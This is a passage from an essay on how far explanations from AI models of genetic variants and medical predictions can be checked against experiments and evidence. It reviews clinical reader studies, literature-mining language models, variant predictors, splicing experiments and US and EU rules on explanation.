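One of the five successes was Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiment, in which the AI highlighted its path. Explanations can also help when they contain contradictions. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, one wrong answer was that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The explanation listed populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction like this, and with 83.3% when it didn't.

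A reader needs only arithmetic to catch the mistake about Brazil, so this result fits the theory well. But only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and the researchers hadn't planned which ones would, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. An explanation also isn't more likely to be true merely because it doesn't contradict itself, and the sentence about the coiled coil is too short to do so.

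Experts can sometimes compare an explanation with the case in front of them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with a scan and a short description of the patient. Some had no AI help. Others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

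Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct a model's errors. Their other results make it likely that some of the benefit came from physicians simply agreeing with the model, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% versus 75%). The physicians' advantage with step-by-step explanations remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference. It was no longer significant when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, but this also removed many of the cases where help could have made a difference.

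The radiologists also don't seem to have caught more of the errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they followed the AI in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain diagnosis. With the list of five, they followed its first choice in 80.0% of cases. The form of an explanation affected how often the radiologists followed the advice, but its correctness had little effect.

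### What could the cardiologist check?

None of these experiments involved judging genetic variants. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* did test explanations on medical geneticists, but for an AI that recognises genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. The study was small and, according to the paper, its findings may not generalise. Fok and Weld's theory is still useful for comparing what an explanation of a variant might contain.

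When the explanation says "the change disrupts a coiled coil," the cardiologist can look in a protein database to see whether a coiled coil lies at that position. But however carefully she reads, she can't check whether this change disrupts it, because she has nothing to compare that claim with, as the person with the maze could compare the path with the walls.

Suppose instead that the explanation cited a laboratory report that protein made with this change had chains that paired half as well as usual. The cardiologist could look up the report and see whether the laboratory had tested this exact variant, what it had measured, and how known harmless variants had behaved in the same assay. This would let her verify the claim about the protein. It wouldn't verify that the variant is pathogenic, but the laboratory classifying the variant could count the result as evidence. If the report didn't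 exist, the explanation would be wrong, but the variant could still be pathogenic.

Readers can misjudge a source even when they are able to look it up. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

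The ratings did contain information about whether the AI was right. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions. The AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a source that supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. These figures give a supportive source a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, slightly less than a laboratory would need to count a finding as supporting evidence about a variant. The lack of a supportive source has a ratio of about 0.27, so it is stronger evidence against the answer than a supportive source is for it.

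Physicians often gave up correct answers when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong one. In cases where the physician started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which sources looked supportive, so the second group of questions may have been harder. But the cardiologist could easily make the same mistake if an explanation cited a real assay of a different variant in the same gene.

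## How can a prediction be traced to an experiment?

A prediction about a variant can be traced to an experiment if somebody has already tested the variant and published the result, or if the explanation suggests a test that somebody then runs. Language models can now do much of the literature search, but they often can't match a paper to the right variant, and they are bad at judging how strong the paper's evidence is. New experiments have confirmed some explained predictions, but mostly by showing that a predicted change in a molecule or cell happens, not that the change causes disease.

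### Finding a result that already exists

If the laboratory wants to know whether anyone has tested the woman's variant, its staff need to search for more than one name, because every variant has several. *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining* (Saadat and Fellay, 2026) gives an example from TLR3, an immune-system gene. The variant is rs121434431 in one database, c.1660C>T in the gene's transcript, and Pro554Ser in the protein, where serine replaces proline at position 554. It is also a change from C to T at position 186,083,346 on chromosome 4, though that number depends on the version of the reference genome. A paper might use any of these names, or just write "the P554S mutant".

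Numbering has also changed over time. The variant behind sickle-cell disease is Glu6Val in older papers and Glu7Val in newer ones, because the older convention didn't count the protein's first amino acid. Searching only for the newer name will miss the older experiments, and using "position 7" from an old paper without converting it can lead to a different variant.

Once the staff have a paper, they need to know which assay it used, in what kind of cell or purified protein, and what the researchers compared the variant with. They also need to know how variants of known effect behaved in the same assay, since the strength of the evidence depends on this. Abstracts usually leave these details out, and in the full text they may be scattered among figures, tables and supplementary files.

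A useful record for the woman's variant might include the finding that protein chains with the change paired 48% as well as normal ones. It would also include the controls from the same assay, in which six known harmless variants scored between 85% and 110% and seven known pathogenic ones scored below 60%. With 13 controls, all classified correctly, the result would count as moderate evidence. Citing the paper's third table, where these figures appear, would let a second person check them in a few minutes without repeating the search.

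### How well do language models read the papers?

Saadat and Fellay tested OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and o4-mini on this work. Only o4-mini reasons before it answers. Both are far behind current models, so newer ones may well make fewer mistakes. The test began with 11,527 variants that ClinGen's experts had classified, of which 1,709 had functional evidence. In their comments, the experts referred to the papers they had used. After dropping papers that software couldn't download and variants whose names it couldn't standardise, Saadat and Fellay had 466 variant-paper pairs.

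The models first received only abstracts, half from papers linked to variants with functional evidence and half from papers cited for other variants. o4-mini flagged 88.5% of the first group and 35% of the second. This is good enough for a first screening, because a paper flagged by mistake only wastes some time. But the model missed about one relevant paper in nine, and a missed paper may contain the only experiment on a variant.

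The models then read the full papers. They had to match the paper to the variant before reporting whether the experiment showed damage or normal function, and could decline to answer if they weren't sure. The published rates imply these counts:

| Result | gpt-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of variant and paper | 466 | 466 |
| Matched the variant | 339 | 323 |
| Reported damage or normal function | 337 | 296 |
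| Agreed with ClinGen's experts | 312 | 285 |
| Agreed when the experts found normal function | 13 of 35 | 24 of 29 |

o4-mini was right in 96.3% of the cases it decided. That sounds excellent, but the experts had found damage in about 90% of those cases, so a program that always answered "damage" would have been right 90% of the time. The results showing normal function are a harder test. gpt-4o-mini reported most of them as damage, and o4-mini did so for 5 of 29. In a clinic, that mistake would turn evidence that a variant is harmless into evidence that it causes disease.

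o4-mini also gave no answer for about 170 of the 466 pairs, mostly because it couldn't match the variant to the paper. Saadat and Fellay designed the system this way, since they consider it more dangerous to attach a result to the wrong variant than to report nothing. Counting these cases, it recovered the experts' conclusion for 61% of the pairs.

Both models did much worse at grading the evidence as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong, agreeing with the experts only 34% to 36% of the time. The grade depends on whether the assay had enough controls and reflected how the gene causes disease, and papers often don't state this in one place. A laboratory could use such a model to find and summarise an experiment, but its staff should grade the evidence themselves.

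The full-paper test also doesn't measure how often a model would report an experiment on a variant that nobody has tested, because experts had cited functional evidence for every variant in it. Laboratories often face untested variants. Saadat and Fellay warn that language models can still draw conclusions that a paper doesn't support, and they suggest software that flags any claim that no text or figure supports.

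### Systems that look up records

Some diagnostic systems check existing records as part of a wider search for the cause of a patient's disease. RareCollab (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks the variants in a patient's genome by how likely they are to be responsible. Four language-model modules each assess a different kind of evidence: ClinVar submissions about the variant, the match between the patient's symptoms and known diseases, the patient's RNA, and computer predictions. RareCollab then combines their assessments to produce the ranking.

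Qi and colleagues tested RareCollab on 119 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for people whose diseases other doctors couldn't identify. All 119 had since been diagnosed. RareCollab ranked the right gene first for 62% of patients and in the top ten for 94%. When the researchers gave the same language model all the evidence at once, without separate modules, it ranked the right gene first for only 14%.

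The researchers tested how much RareCollab depended on existing records of each variant by removing them. The share of patients with the right gene ranked first fell from 62% to 39%, and the share with it in the top ten fell from 94% to 79%. So a good part of the system's success came from finding variants that were already documented. Using those records is a sensible way to make a diagnosis, but the 39% is a better estimate of how the system would do on a variant like the woman's, which has no such record. Even the 62% could be too high for new patients if some of the ClinVar entries came from the teams that had diagnosed the patients in the study.

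RareCollab can use a patient's RNA data, which is closer to an experiment than a prediction that a variant will disrupt splicing, because it shows what the patient's cells did. One patient had two harmful variants in the NBAS gene, one of them deep inside an intron, where most programs would overlook it. The patient's RNA suggested that cells were skipping an exon, and RareCollab ranked the two variants first and second even without any database records. A doctor can check the RNA data for the exon skipping.

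A doctor can only make such checks if the system records where each piece of evidence came from. *DeepBD* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for birth defects that stores the clinician's original description next to the standard terms software derives from it. A separately trained model does the main scoring, and a language model can review and reorder the leading candidates. The evidence from each source stays in its own field. In a test on solved cases, the system ranked a correct variant first 65.8% of the time. Keeping the sources separate lets a reviewer discover that an apparently strong case depends on a single database entry, though it doesn't make any of the sources right.

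### How citations go wrong

A citation in an explanation may fail to lead to an experiment for several reasons. The easiest to catch is a false reference, because anyone who looks it up will notice. Language models sometimes invent papers with believable authors and titles, or give a real paper's identification number with the wrong title.

It takes longer to find out that a real paper doesn't support the sentence that cites it. Suppose the woman's explanation says, "This change disrupts the coiled coil, which holds the protein's two chains together," and cites a study of the protein's structure. The study may well show that the coiled coil holds the chains together, which nobody doubted. But if the study didn't test the change, it doesn't support the claim that the change disrupts the coiled coil.

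The percentages from the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues imply that for about one in five AI answers, most of the physicians who checked the answer found no source that supported it. An answer can be true even if its sources don't support it, but those sources then give the reader no additional reason to believe it.

A citation may also concern a different variant. For example, a laboratory may have tested a change from arginine to glutamine at the position where the woman has a change from arginine to proline. The paper is real and covers the right gene and position, but the two changes can have very different effects. Proline bends a protein chain and tends to break helices, so the woman's variant could easily be more damaging than the one tested. A harmless result for glutamine is therefore weak evidence that her variant is harmless, and even a result showing severe damage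 should count only under the rule for a different change at the same position.

The hardest failure to spot is a source that repeats the prediction. Suppose AlphaMissense gives the woman's variant a high score, and a laboratory submits the variant to ClinVar as likely pathogenic, partly because of that score. A review article then lists the variant as a known cause of disease and cites ClinVar. An explanation that cites the score, the ClinVar record and the review seems to have three independent sources, all of them real and about the right variant. If the other evidence behind the record is weak, most of the explanation's support comes from AlphaMissense. To find this out, the cardiologist would have to trace each source back to an observation of a patient, a cell or a protein.

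### A model trained on experiments still makes predictions

The same loop can affect the models themselves. Özçelik, Kayaalp and Çil explain in *From uncertain variants to functional evidence* that FuncVEP was trained on functional data partly to avoid it.

Özçelik and colleagues report that a model trained on functional data predicted clinical classifications better than models trained on a set of those classifications. They also scored the possible missense variants across human proteins in advance, so the woman's variant would probably have a FuncVEP score.

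That score would still be a prediction. FuncVEP was trained on experimental results for thousands of other variants, but nobody has tested the woman's variant. Its developers also seem to regard its scores as predictions. According to the supplement to the preprint of *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence*, they left experimental results, population frequencies and protein domains out of the model's inputs so that laboratories could use its scores as computational evidence without counting other kinds of evidence twice. If an experiment on the variant does exist, the laboratory should check its controls and then count the experiment itself.

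Even the training labels often did not come directly from experiments. Of the 18,556 training variants described in the supplement, 6,641, more than a third, had no functional result. The developers presumed these were harmless because they were common in the population. Many of the other labels came from comments in ClinVar. A language model called BioBERT sorted the comments that mentioned functional studies, with 97% accuracy, and identified 10,017 missense variants with functional evidence. If its errors were spread evenly, about 300 of these labels would be wrong.

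Clinical classifications also affected how the developers used large-scale experiments. An experiment might give each variant a score from 0 to 1, but the developers needed to label each variant "damaging" or "neutral" for the model. For each study, they chose the cut-off that best separated variants ClinVar listed as pathogenic from those it listed as benign. This was a reasonable way to interpret the scores, but it made the labels depend partly on clinical judgement. FuncVEP is therefore less circular than predictors trained directly on ClinVar, but it isn't completely independent of ClinVar.

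Some methods go further and try to find which training examples led to a particular output. The simplest version removes one example, retrains the model and records the change:

$$\text{influence of example } i = h(x) - h_{-i}(x),$$

where $h(x)$ is the original score for a variant $x$, and $h_{-i}(x)$ is the score from a model trained without example $i$. Suppose the woman's score falls from 0.92 to 0.71 when engineers remove the experiment on the change from arginine to glutamine. They have found an experiment that strongly affected her score. Retraining a large model thousands of times would cost too much, so in practice researchers usually estimate the change.

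This method connects an output to an experiment, but the laboratory measured the effect of glutamine, and the model generalised from that to proline. The influence of 0.21 measures how much the example affected the model's output, and would be just as large if the generalisation were wrong. Knowing about the experiment is still useful, because the cardiologist can read about it and judge whether it applies. She might also discover that the most influential example was mislabelled.

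### Testing a predicted splice site

When nobody has tested a variant, a good explanation can at least suggest what to measure. Researchers at the Broad Institute and their colleagues followed up a prediction from the AlphaGenome Atlas this way while looking for variants that earlier studies of unsolved cases had missed. The Atlas's impact score led them to a variant in DNM1, a gene linked to a severe form of childhood epilepsy, and the predictions behind the score suggested a mechanism. According to Google DeepMind, the variant would create an incorrect splice site, and the cell would then make an abnormally extended protein.

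A cell will either use the new splice site or not, so the prediction is easy to check. As Switzerland Omics describes, the researchers changed 265 letters of DNA, tested 796 variants in five cell lines, and measured which splice sites the cells used. There are 795 possible single-letter changes at 265 positions, so they probably tested nearly all of them. This makes the experiment much more informative than a test of the one variant, because it includes changes that the model predicted would do nothing. Testing only the variants with high scores couldn't have revealed the ones that the model missed.

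The experiment confirmed the predicted effect, and some nearby variants had similar effects. The researchers compared programs by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to 1 if a program can find nearly all the variants that change splicing while flagging few that don't.

| Method | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| AlphaGenome's splicing score | 0.943 |
| Splicing contribution to the Atlas score | 0.943 |
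| SpliceAI | 0.940 |
| Pangolin | 0.939 |

The second row is the most relevant to explanations because researchers directly compared the splicing contribution, which is part of the Atlas's explanation for a variant's high score, with measured splicing. The splicing contribution ranked the variants as well as AlphaGenome's own splicing prediction did. So in this stretch of DNA, a large splicing contribution is a good sign that a variant changes splicing. Finding out whether this holds in other genes would take similar experiments.

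SpliceAI and Pangolin, two older and more specialised programs, did almost exactly as well, so the experiment gives hardly any reason to prefer AlphaGenome for predicting splicing in this region. AlphaGenome's advantage is that it covers many other kinds of effect, which the DNM1 experiment didn't test.

The experiment showed that the variant changes splicing in cells, but not that it caused the patient's epilepsy. To link that change to the disease, doctors rely on what they know about DNM1 from other patients, how well this patient's symptoms fit, and evidence that the extended protein is harmful.

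Another test in the same paper used people instead of cells. Researchers looked for rare variants that affect the levels of 2,028 proteins in the blood of up to 54,189 UK Biobank participants. They found 526 rare variants near a gene called PLA2G7, but as a group these were not clearly linked to the level of the gene's protein. They then kept only the four variants in the top 1% of Atlas scores. People who carried one of these four had protein levels about 1.7 standard deviations lower, and the association was very unlikely to be due to chance.

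This is good evidence that the score can pick out variants that matter in people, which the experiment in cells couldn't show. It is much weaker evidence about mechanism. The result is for four variants together, so one of them might do nothing, and any of them might act in a way the model didn't predict. Switzerland Omics makes this distinction and asks for a more demanding test, in which researchers choose uncertain variants in advance, write down the predicted size and direction of each effect, and then measure it. The Atlas contains 9 billion predictions, so a few successful examples can't show how reliable a typical one is.

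### Explanations that guided a search for antibiotics

Explanations can also help researchers decide what to test when they have too many candidates to test them all. Felix Wong and colleagues used explanations this way in a search for new antibiotics published in 2023. They first measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped bacteria from growing and whether the compounds harmed human cells. They then trained neural networks on the results and used the networks to predict the same two properties for 12,076,365 other compounds, according to *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research*.

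The networks treat a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds. To explain a molecule's high score, the researchers searched for a small part of it that would still get a high score by itself. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which trims away atoms and bonds in many different orders and follows up the most promising results. If several high-scoring compounds share the same part, a chemist can investigate them as a possible new class of antibiotics rather than as separate candidates.

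Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds and found that the active ones were concentrated in the classes the explanations had suggested. One new class worked against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria, MRSA and vancomycin-resistant enterococci. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* notes that it also worked in infected mice.

To tell how much the explanations contributed to a search like this, we need to compare hit rates, the share of tested compounds that prove active. Suppose 1% of randomly chosen compounds are active, compared with 10% of high-scoring compounds and 20% of high-scoring compounds that also share an explained part. The model's scores account for the rise from 1% to 10%, and the explanations for the rise from 10% to 20%. If the last figure were also 10%, the explanations might still help chemists understand the results, but they wouldn't have raised the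 hit rate.

The tests showed that the compounds kill bacteria or stop their growth, and the mouse experiments showed that they can treat an infection in an animal. Neither result depends on the explanation. An earlier neural network found the antibiotic halicin without explaining its prediction, and researchers learned that halicin works by testing it on bacteria.

The explanation also got some support, since compounds with the highlighted parts proved active more often. But a shared part could be a useful sign of activity without causing it. A chemist can check this by changing only that part of the molecule. If the activity disappears, the part matters. Only clinical trials can show whether a compound can safely cure an infection in people.

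### Testing the woman's explanation

The cardiologist can check the sentence about the coiled coil in the same way, by asking where each claim came from and what would test it. The table adds those tests to the earlier breakdown of the explanation. In the table, "curated" describes claims looked up in a record that people maintain, and "inferred" now also covers conclusions that a reader draws. A curated claim can itself be a prediction. Protein databases often record a coiled coil because a program recognised the pattern in the sequence, so it is worth opening the entry to see what the claim is based on.

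The last two claims don't appear in the explanation, but a reader could easily infer them from it. Testing one requires an experiment on the model, and testing the other, a closer look at the patient.

| Claim | Source | Kind | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The variant replaces arginine with proline | Her DNA, read against a standard transcript of the gene | Curated | Sequence RNA from heart muscle to see whether it uses that transcript |
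| It is absent from large population databases | DNA sequencing of many people | Measured | Search newer databases, and check that they covered this position well |
| It lies in a coiled-coil domain | A protein database | Curated | Determine the structure of this part of the protein |
| It disrupts the coiled coil | A fall in a probe's output from 0.91 to 0.34 | Inferred | Make the protein with and without the change and measure how well the chains pair, alongside variants of known effect |
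| Poor pairing weakens the heart muscle | A language model's general knowledge | Inferred | Edit the change into heart muscle cells and measure how strongly they contract |
| The variant is probably pathogenic | The model's score of 0.92 | Inferred | Look for the variant in affected and healthy relatives and in unrelated patients |
| The model gave a high score because of the coiled coil | The reader's interpretation | Inferred | Switch off the coiled-coil feature and see whether the score falls |
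| The variant caused this woman's heart condition | The reader's interpretation | Inferred | Check for other causes, such as high blood pressure or a variant in another gene |

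## What should trust in an interpretable system rest on?

A doctor can't run experiments like these before every decision, so she often has to decide how far to trust a model without them. Philosophers and medical researchers disagree about what could justify that trust. Some think good test results are enough, even if nobody understands how the model works. Others also want explanations, or ask how well science supports the connection between the model and the disease. Test results are the best evidence of whether a prediction is true, as long as the tests covered cases like the patient's. Explanations are more useful for finding faults and challenging decisions.

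### Judging a model by its results

Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for over half a century, and researchers still aren't sure why it works. Theories have sometimes been a worse guide than trials. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong.

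*The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) describes one defence of opaque models as a consistency argument. According to this argument, doctors should judge a model by the same standards of evidence as any other medical intervention, so if they accept lithium because it works in trials, they should accept an opaque model if it works in trials too.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a version of this view called computational reliabilism. They argue that people are justified in believing a model's result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, hospital staff can justifiably trust a chemotherapy dose calculated by a program without knowing how the program reached it, if they have good reason to think the program is reliable. Such reasons can come from checking its results against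 known solutions and experimental data, from testing whether those results are an artefact of the model's simplifications, from its past successes and failures, and from expert judgement.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations can replace these checks. A second program usually produces the explanation, perhaps as a heat map or a decision tree, and the user then needs a reason to believe that program, which may be just as opaque as the first. The concern is fair, but their own approach can address it. Engineers can test an explanation by switching off the feature it names, without understanding the program that produced it. Passing such tests can justify trust in the explanation, but only as a description of the model.

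Good results on stored cases may not carry over to a clinic. Babic, Gerke and colleagues point out that how well a medical AI device works depends largely on how its users behave, and users may trust it too much or too little. To justify trust in the device, a test therefore has to include doctors using it and ideally measure what happens to their patients.

Ratti and Graves, in *Explainable machine learning practices*, start from Alex London's argument that medical tools don't have to be interpretable at the algorithmic level to be trustworthy. They think regulators instead need an explanation of how the developers built and trained the tool and why they made their technical choices. Such an explanation could show, for example, whether the developers had kept the test cases out of the training data, which a list of the features behind one prediction wouldn't reveal.

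### The case for explanations

In *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022), Cinà, Röber and colleagues answer seven criticisms of explanation methods. They agree that explanations can't replace thorough testing, but see no reason to choose between the two. Trials are slow and expensive, often enrol patients unlike those doctors see, and can go out of date quickly. Explanations can save time by exposing bad models before a trial starts. Cinà and colleagues say, without giving figures, that developers discard the vast majority of models at this stage because explanation techniques show them to be clinically implausible.

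In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that explanations can help people study a model's overall behaviour but not judge a single prediction, because users have to rely on intuition to decide whether the explanation makes sense. Cinà and colleagues reply that this depends on the data. If a method highlights the kidney in a scan, a doctor can't tell whether the model recognised a kidney or responded to something else in that part of the image. But if it picks out a patient's body mass index and blood glucose from a health record, the doctor knows what both numbers mean and can consider whether they justify the prediction.

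"Disrupts a coiled coil" is a researcher's label for a change in a model's activity, whereas blood glucose is a measurement of the patient. The two might seem alike, and unlike a patch of a scan, because biologists understand the term "coiled coil". But the cardiologist has to trust the label before she can use what she knows about coiled coils.

Both sides can cite a well-known case. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for other patients. Hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their risk. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home might have sent away some of its most vulnerable patients. People who favour explanations say doctors could spot this problem only because they could see how the model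 treated asthma.

People who favour testing can reply that the prediction was accurate, since patients with asthma were less likely to die given the care they normally received. On this view, the mistake would have been to use a model tested on who dies under normal care to decide who needs that care, and the hospital should have tested it on that decision instead. That is generally right, but somebody has to notice that the two questions differ, and an explanation that mentions asthma might prompt them to.

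Cinà and colleagues also reject the comparison with drugs. They think an AI system is more like an X-ray machine, which only trained specialists may operate because it can go wrong in ways they need to control. They worry more that doctors who can't question a system will end up merely carrying out its recommendations. This is a good reason to want explanations, but it concerns who controls the decision, not whether the prediction is true.

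### The link between the model and the disease

In 2022 the philosopher Emily Sullivan argued that what people can learn about the world from a model often depends less on its opacity than on "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Dermatologists already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so a neural network that classifies photographs of moles can add to their understanding even if its inner workings are obscure. A network meant to detect people's sexual orientation from their faces has no such support, and a complete account of its calculations wouldn't provide any.

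This fits the coiled coil well. The cardiologist mainly doubts whether breaking this coil causes heart disease, and only research on the protein and on patients can settle that. But users may need an explanation to know which link to investigate. Suppose the network for moles has learned that photographs containing a ruler usually show cancer, because dermatologists measure the moles that worry them. The evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer is still sound, but it doesn't support predictions based on the ruler.

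Eamon Duede argued in 2023 that opacity is harmless when scientists use a model only to suggest ideas, which they then justify in some other way. Mathematicians did this in 2021 with a neural network that predicted one property of a knot from several others. They looked at which inputs mattered most and used them to form a conjecture. They found counterexamples to their first version, corrected it and proved the new one. The proof would be just as good if the network had often been wrong. The antibiotic search worked in a similar way, but experiments on bacteria provided the justification instead of a proof.

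Duede's argument applies to the cardiologist if she uses the score to decide which experiment to request, but not if she uses it to choose a treatment, because then no later step would catch a mistake before it reached the patient.

Explanations can also mislead people about causes when the model is accurate and the explanation describes it correctly. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, show how, using simulated data on kidney disease in which they chose the true causes. Their model, trained on 20,000 simulated hospital patients and tested on 100,000 more, had an AUROC of 0.80 and was well calibrated. They then used SHAP values, the method behind the contributions in the AlphaGenome Atlas, to measure how each input affected the predictions.

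| Input | Its role in the simulation | What the explanation showed |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin prescription | Doesn't cause kidney disease, but diabetes causes both | The most important input, raising the predicted risk |
| Smoking | Causes high blood pressure, which causes kidney disease | The least important input |
| Age | Raises the risk of kidney disease | Older patients had a lower predicted risk |

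The result for age comes from using only hospital patients. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 younger people and 100 of every 1,000 older people have kidney disease, and all of them are in hospital. Another 50 of the younger people and 300 of the older people are in hospital for other reasons. Older people are twice as likely as younger people to have the disease, but among hospital patients they are half as likely to have it (100 of 400, compared with 50 of 100).

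A doctor who saw that the model treated old age as protective would probably think it was broken, although its predictions were right for hospital patients. A patient who read that insulin raised their risk might stop taking it, which could be dangerous and wouldn't protect their kidneys. Carriero and colleagues conclude that such explanations describe patterns in the data and don't explain disease. They designed their simulation to produce misleading patterns, so it doesn't show how common such patterns are in real models. But it weakens the idea that a doctor can judge a model by whether its explanations look sensible.

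### Unfamiliar cases, changing conditions and mistakes

These views lead to different advice when a patient's case differs from the ones in the tests. Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability varies from place to place, as it did for Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. People who rely on testing would limit each tool to the uses and patients it has been tested on.

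That limit would be severe for genetic variants. In the study of REVEL and BayesDel, only about 10% of the score ranges in individual genes had enough classified variants to be checked. A strict supporter of testing would have to tell the cardiologist to put little weight on a score in most genes. An explanation of the score for her patient's variant could reveal a fault in it, but wouldn't show how often the model is right in that gene.

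A model's accuracy can also change over time. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a model that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, and when a scan is unclear, the model correctly treats their postcode as a sign of serious disease. If the factory closes five years later, the model may keep doing this, and some patients may have unnecessary surgery. Ordinary records wouldn't easily reveal the mistake, because once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can see whether it would have caused harm. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials could detect it. A faithful explanation might also help, since a doctor who saw that the model used the postcode and knew the factory had closed could warn others.

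The same thing could happen to the woman's score without any change in the biology. In the invented track record, a score like hers has a likelihood ratio of 4. If 10% of the variants that a heart clinic investigates are pathogenic, a variant with this score has a 31% probability of being pathogenic. If the hospital then starts sequencing healthy people, and only 1% of their variants are pathogenic, the probability falls to about 4%. An explanation of the score would be the same in both groups, so it wouldn't reveal the difference.

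The remaining disagreement is over who should answer for a mistake. Some critics say that doctors can't be responsible for the results of a system they don't understand. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners, although few could explain in detail how a scanner works. They add that a doctor who trusts a result still has to decide what to do about it. If a reliable program predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, some doctors will give antibiotics immediately, while others will wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups may believe the prediction, but they are still responsible for what they decide.

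Véliz and colleagues point out that this division isn't always neat. A program that recommends a course of chemotherapy may contain a judgement about how much pain is worth an extra month of life. If the program is opaque, the patient can't find out what that judgement is or object to it. Explanations have a clear purpose here that is unrelated to whether a prediction is true. The law doesn't yet settle the matter, and *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a recent review, calls the division of responsibility for harm from AI-supported diagnoses "incompletely resolved".

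### What US law asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law exempts some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals from instruments, must work with ordinary medical information, and must support professionals' judgement without replacing it. It must also let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software for decisions about a patient.

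*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding FDA guidance from January, explains how developers can meet this last condition. It recommends that they state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how it reaches recommendations, what data they used to develop it, and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out anything missing or unexpected. Software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition, because a doctor is unlikely to have time for a proper review.

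One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and they tell doctors its purpose and summarise its performance. The program still fails because doctors can't see exactly which information it takes from a patient's record. They also can't check whether the developers tested it on separate data, or whether the patients in those data resemble their own, and they don't learn which variables most influenced the recommendation.

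The exemption therefore requires both an explanation (the list of influential variables) and evidence in the form of a track record (the study results). The guidance doesn't call for developers to test whether the listed variables actually drove the recommendation, so an unfaithful explanation could go unnoticed.

Software that doesn't qualify for the exemption stays under the FDA's oversight as a device, so an accurate but opaque program can still reach patients by that route. The FDA counts a patient's genetic sequence data as a pattern from an instrument, so software that analyses such data to work out what a variant means for the patient is a device and can't qualify for the exemption, however good its explanations are.

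### What the EU asks for

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone who thinks it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

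This right entitles people to an explanation but not to evidence, so an organisation could comply by accurately describing how it used a prediction that turned out to be false. The explanation mainly concerns the decision, so it needn't describe the model's internal workings. Other parts of the Act require developers of high-risk systems to achieve suitable accuracy and to state it in the instructions. Those accuracy figures are evidence, but they go to the organisation that uses the system, while the explanation goes to the person affected.

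The right covers systems whose uses are listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment, education and access to public services. It probably wouldn't cover a program that helps diagnose heart disease, because the Act originally classed medical devices as high-risk by a separate route. The woman might therefore have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of her score.

The EU has also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a new regulation moved the deadline for systems listed in the annex by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without changing the duties. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on the same list of systems, so it will probably have little effect before the end of 2027. In *A Frozen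 Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes largely cosmetic and says they only provide more time. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding.

### A report in four parts

Neither set of rules requires a developer to keep explanation and evidence apart when it presents a prediction. A trustworthy report would do so, because a reader who sees a score, an accuracy figure and a biological story in one paragraph can easily take them as three reasons to believe the same thing. For the woman's variant, such a report might look like this:

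| Part | What it would say |
|---|---|
| Score | 0.92, with the model's name and version. This is not a probability. |
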